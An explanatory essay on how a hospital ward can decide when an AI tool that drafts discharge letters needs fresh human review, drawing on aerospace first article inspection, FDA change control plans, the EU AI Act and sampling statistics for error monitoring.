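Some reasons for a new review don't depend on statistics. In aerospace, a manufacturer makes a part by its normal production process and checks every feature against the design. This first article inspection, defined in the standard AS9102, supports the production run until something relevant changes. The International Aerospace Quality Group's *Standards Register* (2026) lists revision C, from June 2023, as the current American edition.

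Ferris (2022), who helped write the revision, describes the inspection in *Flight Worthy* as evidence that a process is capable, both at the start of production and after changes. The *AS9102 Rev C Training* page notes that the inspection doesn't guarantee later parts. So manufacturers infer from one good part only that the process can make good parts, and they use other checks to see that it continues to do so.

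A supplier's manual, Sonaca NA's *AS9102 FAI Standard* (2025), reproduces the list of events after which a manufacturer must decide whether to repeat the inspection. Most of these events have a counterpart on the ward.

| Event in the factory | Counterpart for the letter tool |
|---|---|
| The design changes | The health authority requires a new item in every letter |
| The source, process, tooling, materials or place of manufacture changes | The supplier changes the model or its host, or another ward starts using the tool |
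| The inspection method changes | Doctors get a new checklist, or an AI checker replaces one of them |
| A machine's control program changes | Somebody edits the instructions |
| A natural or man-made event may have harmed the process | The hospital restores its records from a backup |
| The manufacturer corrects a fault that an inspection found | The supplier reports that it has fixed the missing allergies |
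| Production stops for two years | The ward starts using the tool again after a break |

Two years would be far too long for a language model, whose configuration may well have changed several times by then. The two-year limit also counts only time when production is stopped, so a factory that never pauses or changes anything can rely on the same inspection indefinitely. Relying on one review that way would be reckless for a tool whose inputs change with the season.

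Not every event on the list requires a new inspection. According to Ferris, people from several departments must decide together whether a change invalidates the old results. Boeing requires its suppliers to record that decision and who authorised the change. On the ward, no single person would recognise all the events. The IT department hears about a software update, a pharmacist knows the new prescribing rule, and a doctor notices that the patients are different.

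If a change affects only some features, the manufacturer may re-inspect just those, provided the rest passed before and still come from the original process. The hospital could do this with a letter assembled by scripts. If a programmer changes only the script for appointments, the same code still produces the medicine list. But when a model writes the whole letter, adding a sentence about appointments to its instructions could change what it writes about medicines, so the doctor should review the whole letter again.

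### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators face the same problem with medical software. If every update needed a new approval, manufacturers would put off improvements, but an approval that covered every future version would mean little. A provision that Congress added to the U.S. Code in December 2022 lets a manufacturer change an approved device without a new application if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the authorities have already accepted. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes the planned changes.

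Final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the changes must stay within the device's intended use. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* says that a change that fails the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, and that the guidance isn't binding.

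The statute guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market, but they must compare the new device with the version that the regulator cleared, not one changed later under a plan. Otherwise each device could be slightly worse than the one before, and after ten such steps the difference might be large.

The EU's AI Act treats the systems it classes as high-risk similarly. As published in 2024, it requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Providers must also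 collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It moved another deadline to August 2028. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the listed uses keep the same obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

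| | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that need no new assessment | Those consistent with the accepted plan | Those that don't amount to a substantial modification |
| Changes that do | Those outside the plan or failing its criteria, if they would ordinarily need a submission | Unforeseen ones that affect compliance, and any that alter the intended purpose |
| Status in late 2026 | Law since 2022, final guidance since August 2025 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

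Neither the EU rules nor the US rules require a new assessment when only the patients have changed. In the EU, post-market monitoring covers such changes. In the US, a plan can require that someone be notified if the device stops working as intended.

A tool that only drafts letters may fall outside both sets of rules, but a hospital can borrow from them. It could agree with the supplier that a new version of the same model can be used once it passes a stated review, but that a version that also suggests doses needs a new approval. The hospital should be careful about extending the tool's use on its own, because a hospital that uses somebody else's AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties under the EU Act, as Mills explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

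### A procedure for the ward

The hospital first writes down what its approval covers: the kinds of letter, the configuration, the standard and the accepted error rate of 2%. It also decides which letters a doctor will always read. Letters for patients on many drugs are an obvious choice, since a fifth of them are wrong. The doctor also reads two routine letters a day, chosen at random, and adds the results to her score.

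In July this takes about 18 hours, compared with 167 hours to read every letter. If a ten-minute review catches 86% of errors, about 10 wrong letters go out, compared with about 20 if nobody reads any. In January, 400 letters are for patients on many drugs, so the reading takes about 77 hours, and about 16 wrong letters go out, compared with 86 without any review.

The hospital should test its choice on letters it didn't use to make that choice. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that answer questions about patients' records. It looks for the rule that sends the fewest cases to a clinician while still meeting a reliability target, fixes that rule, and then tests it on new cases. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the first needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the second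 only 29.6%. A target of 76% would be far too low for discharge letters, but the example shows that tools with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. The amount also depends on how well the hospital can tell in advance which outputs are likely to be wrong.

After that, the hospital's response depends on what it learns.

| What happens | What the hospital does | When routine letters can go out unread |
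|---|---|---|
| The daily sample is clean | Updates the score | They continue to |
| The daily sample contains an error | Corrects the letter, looks for the cause and searches for other letters with the same fault | They continue to, unless the cause affects many letters or the score reaches its threshold |
| The configuration changes | Keeps the old version in use if it can, and has doctors read every draft by the new one | After 50 clean letters in a row |
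| The input monitor gives a warning | Finds out what changed and reads letters of the kind that has become more common | They continue to, except for that kind |
| The score reaches its threshold | Reads every letter, looks for the cause and checks letters already sent | After it has removed the cause and read 50 clean letters in a row |

If an authority changes the standard, the doctors start reading the affected letters again at once, without waiting for an alarm.

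When the configuration changes, reviewers need a fresh sample of letters. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) considers agents that propose changes to their own instructions and tools, but most of its advice applies to any update. The testers freeze the new version before they draw the sample. If they use the results to improve that version, they have to draw another sample, because the improved version may fit only the old sample. They check that the new version is better than the current one in some respect that matters, and that it is not much worse than a fixed older version on anything they want to protect. They then release it to a few users before everyone else.

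Lonkar hasn't tried this method on a real agent, and it needs a lot of data. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results and is therefore conservative. To show that a new letter tool is at most two percentage points worse than the old one, doctors would have to compare the two on about 15,000 patients' records, even if both did equally well. It is better for the ward to test the new version directly against its 2% limit. After fifty error-free letters, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 5.8%, so the doctor should read one letter in ten for the next month instead of two a day. If those hundred letters are also error-free, the upper bound falls to 2%.

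A warning about the inputs can reveal a problem that the score would miss. Suppose that a tenth of the ward's routine patients now come from another hospital with scanned records, and the tool gets 20% of their letters wrong. The error rate for routine letters rises from 1% to 2.9%, but the score, with its multiplier of 5, still tends to fall and may never give an alarm. The doctor's two random letters a day would include one of these patients only every five days. If the monitor counts scanned pages, she can use it to find their letters. Reading ten of them takes her less than two hours and has an 89% chance of turning up at least one error. If none of the ten has an error, the error rate for scanned records could still be as high as 26%, so she treats these letters like the work of a new tool and reads them all until she has read 50 in a row without an error.

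Rahman and Tabassum used 1.35 million loans to test a rule for when to retrain a credit model. The rule retrains the model after moderate drift only if its estimates have also become less accurate, but always retrains it after a large change in the applicants. This cost about 73% less than retraining every year and made the model only slightly worse at ranking borrowers. The saving is probably overstated, because they chose the thresholds using the same nine years of data. The rule also suits a lender better than a hospital, because a lender eventually learns which borrowers default. The ward gets evidence of harm only by reading letters, so a drift warning should lead staff to read more of them.

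A warning from the input monitor should not lead to more than that by itself, because many changes in the inputs are harmless. The absence of a warning doesn't show that the letters are still good, either. Suppose that the tool gets seriously worse in one month out of ten, and that the monitor gives a warning in half of those months and in a fifth of the others. A warning raises the probability of a serious problem from 10% to about 22%, and a month without one lowers it only to about 6.5%. If the problem would come from a new prescribing rule, a month without a warning doesn't lower the probability at all, because the rule doesn't change the records that the monitor checks. The doctor therefore keeps reading her two letters a day even when nothing seems to have happened.

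If her score reaches the threshold, the ward also has to deal with the letters that went out unread. It can sensibly start from the day the score was last at its lowest, since errors probably became more frequent after that. If the new rule is the cause, a script can find every letter that mentions the blood thinner. Going back to an earlier version of the tool only helps with later letters, so somebody has to phone the family doctors about those already sent. Lonkar makes a similar point about agents, noting that restoring an old configuration doesn't undo what the system has already done outside.

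Full review also takes up doctors' time. If the error rate has risen to 10%, a doctor has to read about 1,930 letters on average to get 50 in a row without an error, which takes about 320 hours. A ward that can't spare a doctor for that long should write its letters without the AI until the supplier has found the fault.
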